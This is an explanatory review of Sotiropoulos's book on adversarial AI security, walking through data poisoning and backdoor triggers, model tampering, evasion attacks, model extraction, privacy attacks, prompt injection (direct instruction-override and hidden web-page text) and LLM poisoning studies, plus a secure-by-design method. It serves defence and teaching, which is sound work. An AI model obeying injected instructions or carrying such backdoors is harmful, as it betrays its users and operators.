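# John Sotiropoulos's "Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies" (2024): argument, method and reception

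## What is the book, and why does it say AI needs its own security?

*Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* (2024) is a practical handbook on AI security by John Sotiropoulos, a security architect. It covers adversarial AI, a term Sotiropoulos uses both for attacks that exploit how an AI model learns or responds and for the study of those attacks. For example, an attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, or alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no change but an image recogniser gives the wrong answer.

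Packt, a publisher of technical books, brought it out on 26 July 2024 at 586 pages. A later printing runs to 602 pages and lists a twentieth chapter, but that one only covers the publisher's extras for buyers, so the book proper still has nineteen. They fall into five parts:

- Part 1 (chapters 1 to 3) covers the basics of AI and of security, and ends with a first attack on a sample service.
- Part 2 (chapters 4 to 6) deals with attacks on a model during its development, such as poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.
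- Part 3 (chapters 7 to 10) turns to finished models in use, which attackers may fool, copy or mine for private data.
- Part 4 (chapters 11 to 16) takes up AI that produces new content, including deepfakes and chatbots.
- Part 5 (chapters 17 to 19) gives organisations a method for building and running AI securely, from the first design to company-wide governance.

When the book came out, Sotiropoulos was a senior security architect at Kainos, a British IT company, where he was responsible for AI security and worked on national-scale systems for government, regulators and healthcare. He had previously been a developer, a chief technology officer, a vice-president of engineering and a chief architect. Kainos's *Knowing the unknowns* (2025) lists him as Head of AI Security. He also co-led the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software that relies on large language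 models (LLMs). The list is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that produces security guidance. *Safeguard your Gen AI journey with the OWASP Top 10* (Sotiropoulos and Wilson, 2023) credits the first edition to a community of nearly 500 experts. Sotiropoulos has since founded his own company, Deep Cyber, and OWASP now lists him as a board director of its generative AI security project. The book draws on OWASP's guidance, so in places he is explaining standards he helped to write.

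### Models, training and inference

The case for treating AI separately rests on a few ideas from machine learning, which Sotiropoulos introduces in chapter 1. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. An image recogniser takes in the colour values of a picture's pixels and gives a score for each thing the picture might show, such as an airplane, bird or truck. Developers train it on correctly labelled pictures rather than writing rules for what an airplane looks like. The training procedure compares the model's output with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. When training ends, the numbers stay fixed. Using the finished model on new pictures is called inference.

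The model's answer to an input x can be written f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. The loss, L(f(x; θ), y), measures how far that answer is from the correct label y. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the training pictures small. Inference computes f(x; θ) for a new x with θ held fixed. An attacker can change θ by poisoning the training data, or alter the input x to a finished model so that it gives the wrong answer. The second kind of attack is called evasion, and it leaves θ unchanged.

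(That description fits supervised learning, the commonest kind. Chapter 1 also covers unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions.)

The book covers two kinds of AI model. Predictive AI classifies inputs or predicts values, as image recognisers, spam filters and programs that estimate loan risk do. Generative AI produces new content, as chatbots and image generators do. Sotiropoulos takes predictive AI first, partly because it is older and more settled. Most of what he establishes there also applies to generative AI. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (2025), a paper on AI as both the target and the instrument of attacks, places language models within deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), which is part of machine learning, itself a part of AI. Language models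 therefore share some general characteristics with other AI, but not everything true of a chatbot holds for an image recogniser.

### Securing the sample service

Sotiropoulos says at the start of chapter 3 that he aims to show why traditional cybersecurity is "inadequate" against adversarial attacks. To show this, he first does the traditional security work fairly thoroughly.

Sotiropoulos starts with the three classic aims of conventional security: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody without authority changes the data in storage or in transit) and availability (users can reach the system when they need it). He then describes threat modeling, in which a team lists a system's assets, trust boundaries and likely attacks in order to choose defences, and the practice of running security checks early in development instead of just before release. AI complicates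 this routine a little. Developers of ordinary software can often work with made-up data, but machine learning depends on real data, which may be sensitive, so even a development machine needs protection, and the finished model is a new kind of valuable file.

The book next introduces its example system, ImRecS (Image Recognition Service), a small web application in which a user uploads a picture and a model returns a label. Sotiropoulos says it is meant to demonstrate concepts, not to serve as a blueprint for production. He uses ordinary access controls to protect the model against theft and tampering, then scans everything that went into the service.

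A scan of the Python source code finds no significant problems, but the service's third-party code is less secure. An outdated image-handling library has known vulnerabilities, which an upgrade fixes. The container (the sealed package of software in which the service runs) includes a remote-login program with critical flaws that had no fix when Sotiropoulos was writing. ImRecS doesn't need the program, so he deletes it. The same scanner also finds a private encryption key in the source folders. The key could easily have ended up in a shared code repository, so he excludes its folder from the repository.

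Two further checks cover notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, which a conventional security team may never have encountered. Data scientists tend to work in notebooks and sometimes install software from inside them with a one-line command. A scanner that reads only the project's official list of dependencies will miss this software. Sotiropoulos therefore converts the notebooks to plain code and scans that. He also adds a tool made for notebooks, which can also look for personal information left in them.

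The model file gets a separate check. Python programmers have long saved models in a format called pickle, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone loads it, so anyone who can alter the file can take over the computer of the engineer who opens it. Ordinary vulnerability scanners will not detect this, because they check libraries and packages, and a model file is neither. ImRecS uses a different format, and a specialised scanner finds no problems in its models.

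### Fooling the model without breaking in

Once the service is secure, Sotiropoulos asks the reader to imagine ImRecS in a more serious role, detecting airplanes and alerting a border force to attempted intrusions. Criminals who want to fly in unnoticed cannot break into the service or tamper with the model. Their only remaining option is to use AI to subvert how the model responds to its inputs.

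Sotiropoulos explains how this works in chapter 7, which continues the same story. The attacker calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the model's error, and alters the picture while leaving the model's parameters, θ, fixed, whereas training adjusts θ to reduce the error. A person still sees an airliner in the altered picture.

In chapter 3, Sotiropoulos concludes that traditional controls do very well at protecting the environment AI runs in and the files that make it up, "but not the logic embedded in its brain – the ML model".

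It helps to hold the attack against the three classic aims. Nobody has read anything secret. Nobody has changed the model file, and a cryptographic fingerprint of it would still match. The service is up and answers promptly. By the definitions with which the chapter opened, then, all is well, and the airplane gets through. (One could stretch "integrity" to cover the correctness of a system's answers as well as the state of its data, and the attack would then count as a violation of it. But none of the scans in the chapter tests for integrity in that sense, so the practical gap remains.)

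The underlying reason is that a model learns its behavior in training. In ordinary software, a wrong decision usually comes from a mistake in the code, which a reviewer or scanner has at least a chance of finding. In ImRecS, the criteria for recognizing an airplane are spread across the model's learned numbers, so a code scanner can pass every line of the program without detecting which pictures the model will get wrong.

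### How much the demonstration proves

It proves that conventional security is insufficient, not that it is unnecessary. Sotiropoulos never suggests otherwise, and he spends most of the chapter applying it. The scenario also depends on it, because the criminals resort to doctored images only when the service is hardened. If they could replace the model file or get in with the stray private key, they would have little reason to alter images. "Inadequate" at the head of the chapter is best read as "not enough by itself".

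Sotiropoulos's "conventional" security also includes the notebook scanner and the model-file scanner, although both exist only because of AI. He distinguishes a system's containers and files, which can be inspected, from a model's behaviour, which has to be tested. It seems to me that a security team shouldn't discover this difference only after launch. The distinction supports his fairly modest demand that a risk assessment of a system that uses AI should include attacks on the model's behaviour.

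The aircraft example has a weakness, however. To change the pixels of a surveillance image, the criminals must gain access to it between the camera and the model, and preventing that is a job for conventional security. A website that accepts uploads doesn't present this obstacle, since the attacker supplies the picture. Researchers at RAND, the American policy research institute, make this objection to the early experiments in general, because altering every pixel is impractical in the physical world, where an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. They also describe an attack that avoids the problem. In 2017 T. B. Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a sufficiently large sticker with a colourful pattern that can fool an image classifier when it is physically present in the scene. A patch on the fuselage would need no access to the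 camera or the systems behind it. The argument of chapter 3 therefore still holds, but the attack that best fits the border scenario is a sticker that people on the ground can see, rather than an invisible change to the pixels.

A wrong answer also doesn't always help the attacker. In the simplest of the chapter 7 attacks, Sotiropoulos gets the model to label an airliner as a warplane, which would be unlikely to reassure a border force. Slower methods do get planes labeled as birds. One successful attack on a teaching service shows that a vulnerability exists, but not how often criminals will find it worth exploiting.

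NIST, the US standards agency, also supports the general point that AI needs its own security. It warns that AI systems can malfunction when exposed to untrustworthy data, that attackers are exploiting this, and that no foolproof defence exists yet. If defences inside the model are also imperfect, an organisation has all the more reason to keep the ordinary ones around it.

### Whom the book addresses

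Sotiropoulos writes mainly for security professionals and for the developers and engineers who build AI. The security professionals include architects, analysts, engineers, incident responders and penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The part on secure by design, the principle of considering security from the start of a system's development, also sets out an approach for leaders who have to organise such work.

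Sotiropoulos, Packt and O'Reilly don't quite agree on what readers should know beforehand. In the preface, Sotiropoulos assumes no expertise in AI or machine learning, calls a basic understanding of security "beneficial", and says the ideal background is a taste for tinkering, especially in Python. Chapter 1 is likewise written for professionals with little or no experience of AI. Packt's description tells buyers they will need a basic understanding of security, machine learning concepts and Python. O'Reilly, which carries the book in its online library, recommends familiarity with all three and grades the book "Intermediate to advanced".

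The disagreement over machine learning is smaller than it looks. Chapter 1 requires no knowledge of the subject, but it moves quickly from the definition of AI to neural networks and ChatGPT, and by chapter 7 the reader is working with gradients and three mathematical measures of how much a picture has changed. A security engineer who knows no machine learning can start at page one, as the preface says, but will have to learn quickly. Python is harder to do without, since even the first defences, in chapter 3, consist largely of commands and code to run.

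## How does it teach attacks by building and breaking sample systems?

In chapter 2, Sotiropoulos has the reader build a sample system to attack. An ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory or a rented cloud machine is enough. The first notebook uses Wine, a small practice dataset that comes with a popular Python library. Each row lists 13 attributes of a wine and assigns it to one of three classes. This lets the reader work through the ideas of chapter 1 once on data small enough to print and inspect.

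The next system, ImRecS, uses a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of learned numbers across a picture. Each grid responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine the responses into larger shapes. Sotiropoulos trains the model on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, including airplanes, birds, cats and ships. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so the model's input is 3,072 numbers. The reader saves the trained model and puts it behind a web interface that other programs can call. Chapter 3 adds the upload page and the containers.

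From chapter 4 onwards, the reader usually attacks a sample system first and then defends it. For attacks on predictive AI, the exercises rely heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library of ready-made attacks and defences. ART hides most of the mathematics, which keeps the exercises short, but a reader can finish one without knowing why it worked.

### Poisoning and the cyan square

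In the first attack in chapter 4, which is crude, the attacker adds wrongly labelled pictures to the training set and hopes the model gets worse. Sotiropoulos reports mixed results, because the pictures contain no cue from which the model could learn when to make the mistake.

He then adds a trigger to create a backdoor. The attacker pastes a cyan square into the corner of some airplane pictures and labels them "bird". The model learns to associate the square with birds, and afterwards it classifies pictures containing the square as birds.

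CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Sotiropoulos holds back 20% of them to check progress, which leaves 40,000, including roughly 4,000 airplanes. If an attacker altered 200 of the airplane images, that would be 0.5% of the training set and about 5% of its airplanes (this calculation is not in the book).

If those 200 airplanes carry only a wrong label, some 3,800 correctly labelled ones pull the other way, and the model has no general feature by which to tell the two groups apart. The easiest way to keep the average loss low is to go on calling airplanes airplanes. The square changes this, since every airplane that has one is a "bird" and every airplane without one is an "airplane". Training can now satisfy both sets of labels at once. The finished model still does well on ordinary test pictures, because none of them contains the square, and so a routine accuracy test gives no warning.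 (Whether 200 pictures would be enough for ImRecS, and whether the trigger would also turn trucks into birds, are things a tester would have to measure.)

For the poisoning attack, Sotiropoulos assumes an attacker who can already reach the data, the models and the pipeline (the automated steps that turn data into a released model), either after breaking in and moving through the network or as a malicious insider. Such a person could do plenty of other damage, but poisoning might still appeal to them because it is hard to notice and because the backdoor comes back each time the company retrains on the same data.

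The defences therefore start with conventional security, which means giving people only the access they need, encrypting the data, and hashing or signing it so that later changes can be detected. Sotiropoulos wants automated tracking, approvals, monitoring and alerts to tie these measures together. He recommends the platforms that many teams already use to manage machine learning, which can record every version of a dataset and where it came from. A signature shows only that nobody has changed the data since it was signed, so it can't reveal poison added earlier. That is one reason the chapter adds tests of the model itself, again with ART.

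Sotiropoulos also covers clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters the pictures but leaves the labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

### Tampering and the supply chain

Chapter 5 moves from attacks on the training data to attacks on the model file. Sotiropoulos hides small pieces of functionality inside the model as a Trojan horse, which can degrade its answers or open a backdoor. One method uses the pickle format, the danger he scanned for in chapter 3. He also covers reprogramming, a more advanced way to hijack a model for a job its owner never intended, and has the reader build an Android app to show a tampered model at work.

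Chapter 6 covers supply chain attacks, which don't require access to the target's own systems. Few teams can produce enough training data themselves, so they download it, along with software packages and ready-trained models. Sotiropoulos points out that an attacker can more easily publish a poisoned dataset than break into a company and poison its data. This makes the cyan square much more plausible than the insider story in chapter 4 does.

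For both kinds of attack, Sotiropoulos recommends a controlled working environment. Data scientists install packages from a private repository instead of the open internet, scanners check for known vulnerabilities, and a tool called MLflow tracks models. This is sound practice, but the scanners don't detect poisoned training data, such as images with cyan squares added.

### Evasion

In the notation used earlier, an attacker who attempts evasion looks for a perturbation δ, a change to the input x, such that

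f(x + δ; θ) ≠ f(x; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The model gives a different answer for the altered picture, and the alteration stays below a small bound ε. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

There are several ways to measure the size of a change to a picture. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. Sotiropoulos describes the L1 norm as the features to alter, which is a bit loose. Strictly, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and the number of altered values is usually called L0.

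By chapter 7, ImRecS has replaced its home-made model with ResNet50, a public, pre-trained network that handles larger pictures. The company's chief technology officer blogs about the upgrade. The attackers read the blog, so they can download the same network and practise on their own machine.

The simplest technique is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y)).

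The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each colour value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM changes every value by ε in that direction. Changing a single value this much has almost no effect, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the effects of changing them all add up.

FGSM does rather poorly on the three test photographs. Apart from the warplane label already mentioned, it produces only two airship labels, and it never gets a plane classified as a bird, which is the attackers' goal. A larger ε gives more convincing errors but makes the change visible. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack works out which few pixels matter most and alters only those. It is slow, but it works on all three photographs, getting planes classified as house finches and juncos. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the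 chosen label, and takes 30 minutes per picture on a powerful workstation. Projected Gradient Descent takes many small steps and, after any step that goes too far, brings the picture back within the bound. Sotiropoulos calls it a benchmark for testing how robust a model is.

He also makes an adversarial patch, like the sticker described earlier, and uses it to hide a car from a camera system. He aims for the label "tabby cat", but the model outputs "Siamese cat", "fox squirrel" or occasionally "airliner", depending on where the patch sits. He writes that patches don't require detailed knowledge of the model, but his example computes the patch against a local copy of ResNet50, so it doesn't test that claim.

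The examples with three photographs and a car show that the weakness is real and the tools are easy to get, and a team can run the same tests on its own model. But they don't measure how often the attacks succeed. They also depend on the attackers having an exact copy of the target, which a company wouldn't give them if it had trained a private model. Sotiropoulos cautions that ImRecS is a demonstration, not a blueprint for production, and the same caution applies to the attack results.

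On the defensive side, Sotiropoulos distinguishes reactive measures, which detect and blunt attacks as they arrive, from proactive ones, which harden the model beforehand. He suggests layering them, for example by cleaning up inputs before the model sees them and also using adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures:

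minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

In adversarial training, the inner maximization finds the attack that most increases the model's error, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to reduce that error. This takes more computation than ordinary training because every step includes an attack, and it prepares the model mainly for the kind and size of change used in training. A bound meant for faint changes across the whole image doesn't cover a patch, which changes a small area heavily.

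### Copying the model and mining its data

An attacker who can't download the target model can try to copy it. In the extraction attacks Sotiropoulos describes in chapter 8, the attacker sends chosen inputs to the service, records the predictions or confidence scores, and trains a new model on the results. With enough queries, the new model behaves much like the original. Confidence scores help because "airplane, 62%" reveals more than "airplane" alone.

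RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of copying a model as low to moderate when the service has no access controls or query limits. It adds that attackers can safely search a stolen copy for vulnerabilities before attacking the original. This supplies the step missing from the evasion exercise, although an attack tuned on an approximate copy may not work on the original.

Sotiropoulos's defences against extraction are prevention (access control, encryption, a hardened model), detection, and what he calls recovery. The owner can't take back a copied model, so recovery means identifying the clone and limiting the harm it does. To help identify clones, the owner can watermark the model by building in an unusual response that a copy is likely to inherit.

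Chapter 9, *Privacy Attacks*, covers attacks on the data used to train a model. Model inversion tries to reconstruct that data from the model's answers. Inference attacks deduce facts about the data, such as, in Sotiropoulos's example, the average age of the people whose records trained a health model. In the chapter's section *Membership inference attacks*, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If everyone in the set was a patient at a certain clinic, confirming that someone's record was included reveals medical information about them. Such attacks can work because models often answer more confidently on examples they trained on.

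Chapter 10 covers the defences. Anonymisation removes identifying details. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise, so that the trained model is nearly the same whether or not any one person's record was included. Federated learning trains the model where the data is already held, and two cryptographic methods allow computation on data that stays hidden. Noise usually reduces accuracy, so an organisation has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

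### From deepfakes to a recipe chatbot

Part 4 begins with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. One generates fake pictures, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes. Good generators can make deepfakes, which are convincing false images or recordings of people. Sotiropoulos also uses GANs to attack other models. Chapter 12 also includes mitigations.

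In chapter 13, the reader builds FoodieAI, the recipe chatbot. It is a very different target from ImRecS because the developer doesn't own the model. Sotiropoulos describes how such an application sends text to a large language model hosted by a company such as OpenAI and gets text back, so the developer doesn't have to run the model but loses the flexibility of doing so. FoodieAI uses LangChain, a framework that lets an application switch between models and connect them to other tools.

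The chatbot also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model information it didn't learn in training. The application turns each document into embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. When a user asks a question, the application finds the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. The model receives the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question as one stretch of text.

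### Prompt injection

That single stretch of text makes prompt injection possible. In the direct form, the user types the attack. Sotiropoulos uses a well-known early example in which an application prompts a model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contains an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt. The model prints the taunt. Vendors have since blocked this particular trick.

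In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in material that the application fetches. Sotiropoulos cites Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who hid a harmless instruction on a web page in white type on a white background. Researchers at the security blog Embrace The Red shrank the hidden text to one pixel, so that a user who asked Bing's chatbot to summarise the page would trigger the attack without seeing it. The indirect form is more worrying because the user is the victim.

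Chapter 14 uses a simple pricing document to illustrate the risk from retrieved documents. In the section *Risks from bringing your own data*, Sotiropoulos calls the example oversimplified and says that a real application would normally restrict which sources it trusts. The main point still holds, because a trusted source can contain text written by outsiders, as a company's inbox and customer reviews do.

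The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. A recipe bot might quote an absurd price. If the model can read private files or run code, the same attack can leak data or give the attacker control of a machine.

Sotiropoulos acknowledges that no single measure stops prompt injection, because the model receives content and instructions mixed together. He proposes layers of defence and divides the responsibility for them. The vendor protects the hosted model and access to it, the developer protects the application, and anyone who hosts their own model takes on more of both responsibilities.

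Later official advice supports him. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, and the Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the same way. It advised designing systems so that a successful injection can do little damage. OWASP's *Input threats* also lists limiting the effect of unwanted behaviour as a general control. For a developer this probably matters more than any filter, because no prompt can extract payment details that FoodieAI cannot access.

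### Poisoning a language model

In chapter 15 Sotiropoulos returns to poisoning and looks for the places where an application developer is exposed to it. One is retrieval, where an attacker who can alter the stored documents or their embeddings can change the chatbot's answers without any training. The change affects every user whose question retrieves the altered passage.

The other is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on one's own examples. Sotiropoulos calls it the closest that most developers of such applications get to training a model. A rare phrase in the fine-tuning examples can serve as the trigger, as the cyan square did earlier. The controls on training data from chapter 4 apply again, but to a much smaller dataset that a person could read.

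Privacy attacks also apply to language models. *Defenses and mitigations for privacy attacks*, in chapter 16, advises checking a supplier's data protection policies, making sure the supplier won't train on your data, and testing open models for memorised private information.

The book spends less space on poisoning during the original, large-scale training, which it treats as a supply chain risk. Sotiropoulos reasons that direct attacks on this training are less likely because only specialised organisations carry it out. That was reasonable in 2024, but a study from October 2025 makes it less reassuring. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training text. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor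 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

These results suggest that the percentage of training data an attacker controls is the wrong measure of the threat. Many people had assumed that an attacker needed a certain percentage, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. The 200 doctored airplanes above made up 0.5% of a training set, while 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the text used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The attacker also doesn't have to get into an AI company, since these companies train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

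The experiment's backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared, and the models were much smaller than the leading chatbots. A real attacker would still have to get the documents past a company's data filters, and planting something more harmful may well be harder. But a developer who builds on somebody else's model can't search its training text for 250 documents, and ordinary tests will miss the trigger phrase for the same reason they miss the cyan square.

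## How does it turn the attacks into a method for securing AI?

By the end of chapter 16, the book has described many attacks and some defences for each. No team could apply every defence, and few would need to, so in Part 5 Sotiropoulos offers a way to choose among them. Chapter 17 covers the design of a single system, chapter 18 its automatic checks, and chapter 19 the wider company.

Sotiropoulos calls the method secure-by-design AI and bases it on the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart, CISA, published these in November 2023 with agencies from other countries. They divide the life of an AI system into four stages:

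- **Design.** Staff learn about the threats to AI. The team models the threats to its own system and considers security when it chooses a model.
- **Development.** The team checks its suppliers, documents and protects its data, models and prompts, and keeps track of shortcuts it will have to fix later.
- **Deployment.** The team secures the infrastructure, protects the model from theft and tampering, plans for incidents, and releases the system only after testing its security.
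- **Operation and maintenance.** The team monitors the system's behaviour and inputs, tests updates before they go out, and shares what it learns.

Most of this would be good advice for any software. The agencies tell a team to model its threats, but the team still has to work out which threats a picture recogniser or a recipe chatbot faces. Sotiropoulos brings in the attacks from the earlier chapters for this step.

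### A threat list short enough to use

New variants of these attacks appear constantly, so Sotiropoulos sorts them into categories that should outlast any particular variant. He draws on published lists from three organisations. The first is ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. Sotiropoulos values it for showing how one step of an attack leads to the next. Its standard data format also lets a company connect its threat model to the tools it already uses to follow news of real attackers. The second is the 2023 edition of NIST's list, which classifies the attacks themselves. The third is the OWASP AI Exchange, a collection of threats and controls.

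Sotiropoulos builds his own threat library from these. Most of its entries correspond one-to-one with NIST's, but he adds ordinary cybersecurity threats and more detail on the supply chain, because real systems face those threats too. He leaves out many of NIST's subcategories, arguing that too much detail can overwhelm the people doing the threat modeling.

I think that's the right choice for a working document, though it has a drawback. A single line for "data poisoning" covers both wrongly labelled pictures and the clean-label attacks of chapter 4, so a team that checks its labels and ticks the line off has dealt with only the first. The library therefore works best for someone who has read the chapters behind it.

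### The supermarket app

Chapter 17 applies the method to an extended version of FoodieAI. In Sotiropoulos's scenario, the chatbot's pilot has been popular, and the supermarket chain wants to launch it as a mobile app. A shopper photographs a dish, and the phone sends the picture to the supermarket's recognition service. The service identifies the ingredients, matches them with its database and returns a list, which the phone sends to the chatbot. The chatbot then suggests recipes and gives advice on nutrition and health. Because the app combines predictive and generative AI, both halves of the book apply to it.

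The team starts by drawing the trust boundary, the line around the parts whose security is its own responsibility. Sotiropoulos puts a good deal outside it:

- the social login service that authenticates users
- ChatGPT, the hosted language model
- Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, two sites that supply ready-made models
- an external database of images for recognising ingredients
- the sales and marketing system, which supplies ingredient data, prices and user reviews
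- the mobile app itself, which he assigns to another team to keep the example simple.

The team can't secure these systems, but it has to secure its communication with them. Next it lists what is worth protecting. Here that means commercial data, which sits in the ingredients database, the fine-tuning examples and the embeddings made from them. (Microsoft likewise advises starting with assets, not attacks.)

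Sotiropoulos also states that the system contains no personal data. A real supermarket might find that hard to maintain, because people who want nutrition advice will tell a chatbot that they are diabetic or pregnant. If the service keeps the conversations, it holds health information.

With the threats listed, the team ranks them. In the simplest version, Sotiropoulos gives each threat a score:

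risk score = likelihood × impact.

A risk owner, the person responsible for that area of risk, guides the process and signs off the result. The team then matches the threats to defences. Sotiropoulos recommends standard controls where they exist, such as those in OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a checklist for ordinary applications. Engineers already understand these controls, and existing tools often support them.

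The three threats below illustrate how this works. They are not from the book, and the scores, out of 5, are invented.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hides instructions in a product review | 3 | 4 | 12 | Keep reviews out of the prompt; take prices straight from the database |
| A user replaces the ingredient list with instructions | 5 | 2 | 10 | Accept only items that are in the ingredients database |
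| A downloaded recogniser contains a backdoor | 1 | 3 | 3 | Use an official source, check the file, test the model |

The altered ingredient list is easy to miss without the boundary. The list starts in the supermarket's own service and ends in its own chatbot, so it looks safe. But on the way it passes through the shopper's phone, and the shopper can make the phone send anything. A standard control deals with this, because the server can reject every item that isn't in the database. (It could also send the list straight to the chatbot and avoid the detour.)

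The review is harder to check because it is free text and the server has no list of permitted values for it. Its impact is higher because it also affects other customers.

The formula gives a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5), although a company may want to treat them very differently. The likelihoods are also guesses, since nobody has good figures on how often people attack recipe chatbots through reviews. The sign-off at least means that a named person has accepted the guess. Sotiropoulos notes that organisations usually expand the formula, often by measuring impact in money, which improves the impact score but not the likelihood.

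The next step after design is testing, which Sotiropoulos says is well understood for traditional applications. He names three tasks that AI adds: checking third-party models, looking for anomalies in the data, and measuring how well a model resists adversarial inputs. He points to a newer OWASP standard for language models, which sets three levels of assurance according to how sensitive the data is. The level FoodieAI needs therefore depends on the assumption about personal data, and would probably be higher if it stored health information than if it stored only prices.

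### MLSecOps

MLSecOps builds the security checks into a team's routine for developing, releasing and monitoring models. This is meant to prevent the team from running the checks once, before launch, and then retraining the model a month later without repeating them.

Sotiropoulos describes the method as a combination of two existing practices, DevSecOps and MLOps. DevSecOps builds security into the development and running of ordinary software. MLOps automates the work on a model, from preparing the data through training to monitoring. In his view, MLOps gives a company good records and control but has never emphasized security as much as DevSecOps does.

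Early attempts to combine security with MLOps added security tools here and there. Sotiropoulos wants a more deliberate approach, which he calls MLSecOps 2.0. The stages of a project vary with the model, its data and where it runs, but some steps recur, such as obtaining a model from outside. He defines a reusable pattern of checks for each of these steps. Ideally, one program runs all the checks, and he thinks the continuous integration pipeline, which automatically builds and tests software whenever someone changes it, suits this well.

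The reader builds a small version with Jenkins, an automation program, and MLflow. Sotiropoulos then applies it to the supermarket app, whose team has fine-tuned the public ResNet50 network to recognise ingredients. The pipeline scans the model for malware and for hidden instructions like those found in pickle files. It also registers the file's hash so that a later step can check for tampering before release. As with signed data, the hash can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when it was downloaded.

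The chatbot fits this pattern less well. The supermarket has no file to scan or hash, because the language model runs on somebody else's computers. Sotiropoulos also notes that the model's output varies from one run to the next, that retrieved documents greatly widen the range of inputs, and that a general-purpose model needs broader evaluation than an image recogniser. These differences have led to a separate practice, LLMOps, which he connects to MLSecOps.

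Because a chatbot's output varies, each test has to run many times, and again whenever the supplier changes the model. If an injection works on 2% of attempts, a single test will miss it 98% of the time, and 100 independent tests will all miss it with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A scan of a model file needs only one run because it gives the same result every time.

### The company, and "Trustworthy AI"

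Chapter 19 arranges its advice by the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use. Under Identify, Sotiropoulos adds AI to existing risk management. After sixteen chapters on threats, he concedes that research has produced a vast array of them, many of which may never occur outside a laboratory or may not matter to a given organisation. This explains why his method puts so much weight on choosing which threats to address.

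Under Protect, Sotiropoulos wants policies on acceptable uses of AI and would make threat models mandatory. The remaining functions, Detect, Respond and Recover, cover a system in operation. Sotiropoulos says AI changes monitoring because its requests and responses vary so much, and he suggests using AI to spot anomalies. (A detector of that kind is also a model, so an attacker may be able to fool it as well.)

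Sotiropoulos advises companies to build up their rules gradually and from two directions, because a company that waits for the perfect framework will find it out of date before finishing the first version. The head of security sets company-wide rules, starting with the largest risks, while individual projects get guardrails, or limits within which they can experiment. The company revises both as it learns.

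Security is only part of what the company has to manage. In chapter 17, Sotiropoulos uses "Trustworthy AI" to cover both security and safety, with ethics in a vital role. Chapter 19 is less clear, because it lists ethics, safety, misuse and Trustworthy AI side by side as new dimensions of company security. Security deals with people who attack a system, while safety also covers harm that nobody intended. If FoodieAI's recogniser fails to detect ground nuts in a sauce and the chatbot recommends the dish to someone with an allergy, there is no attacker to model, and the threat library might not include the problem. A team that follows the method needs a separate list of ways the system could hurt people without an attacker.

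### Revised standards and the arrival of agents

Several of the standards behind the method have changed. NIST replaced the 2023 edition of its attack list in March 2025. It had added a sixth function, Govern, to its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, five months before the book came out, but chapter 19 is built on the older five. The chapter covers governance anyway, so readers lose little. OWASP released version 5.0 of the ASVS in May 2025, and its 2025 Top 10 for language models adds entries for leaked system prompts and weaknesses in embeddings. MITRE updates ATLAS continually.

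These revisions barely weaken the method, because a team can put the new lists into the threat library and follow the same steps. Sotiropoulos's later work for the UK government continues in the same direction. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which builds on the same guidelines as the book and adds a fifth stage, the safe disposal of a system at the end of its life. OWASP credits Sotiropoulos with the implementation guide, which explains how to put the code into practice. The code has since become a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes his guide as part of the standard, but ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, published it as a companion report to the standard, which contains the requirements.

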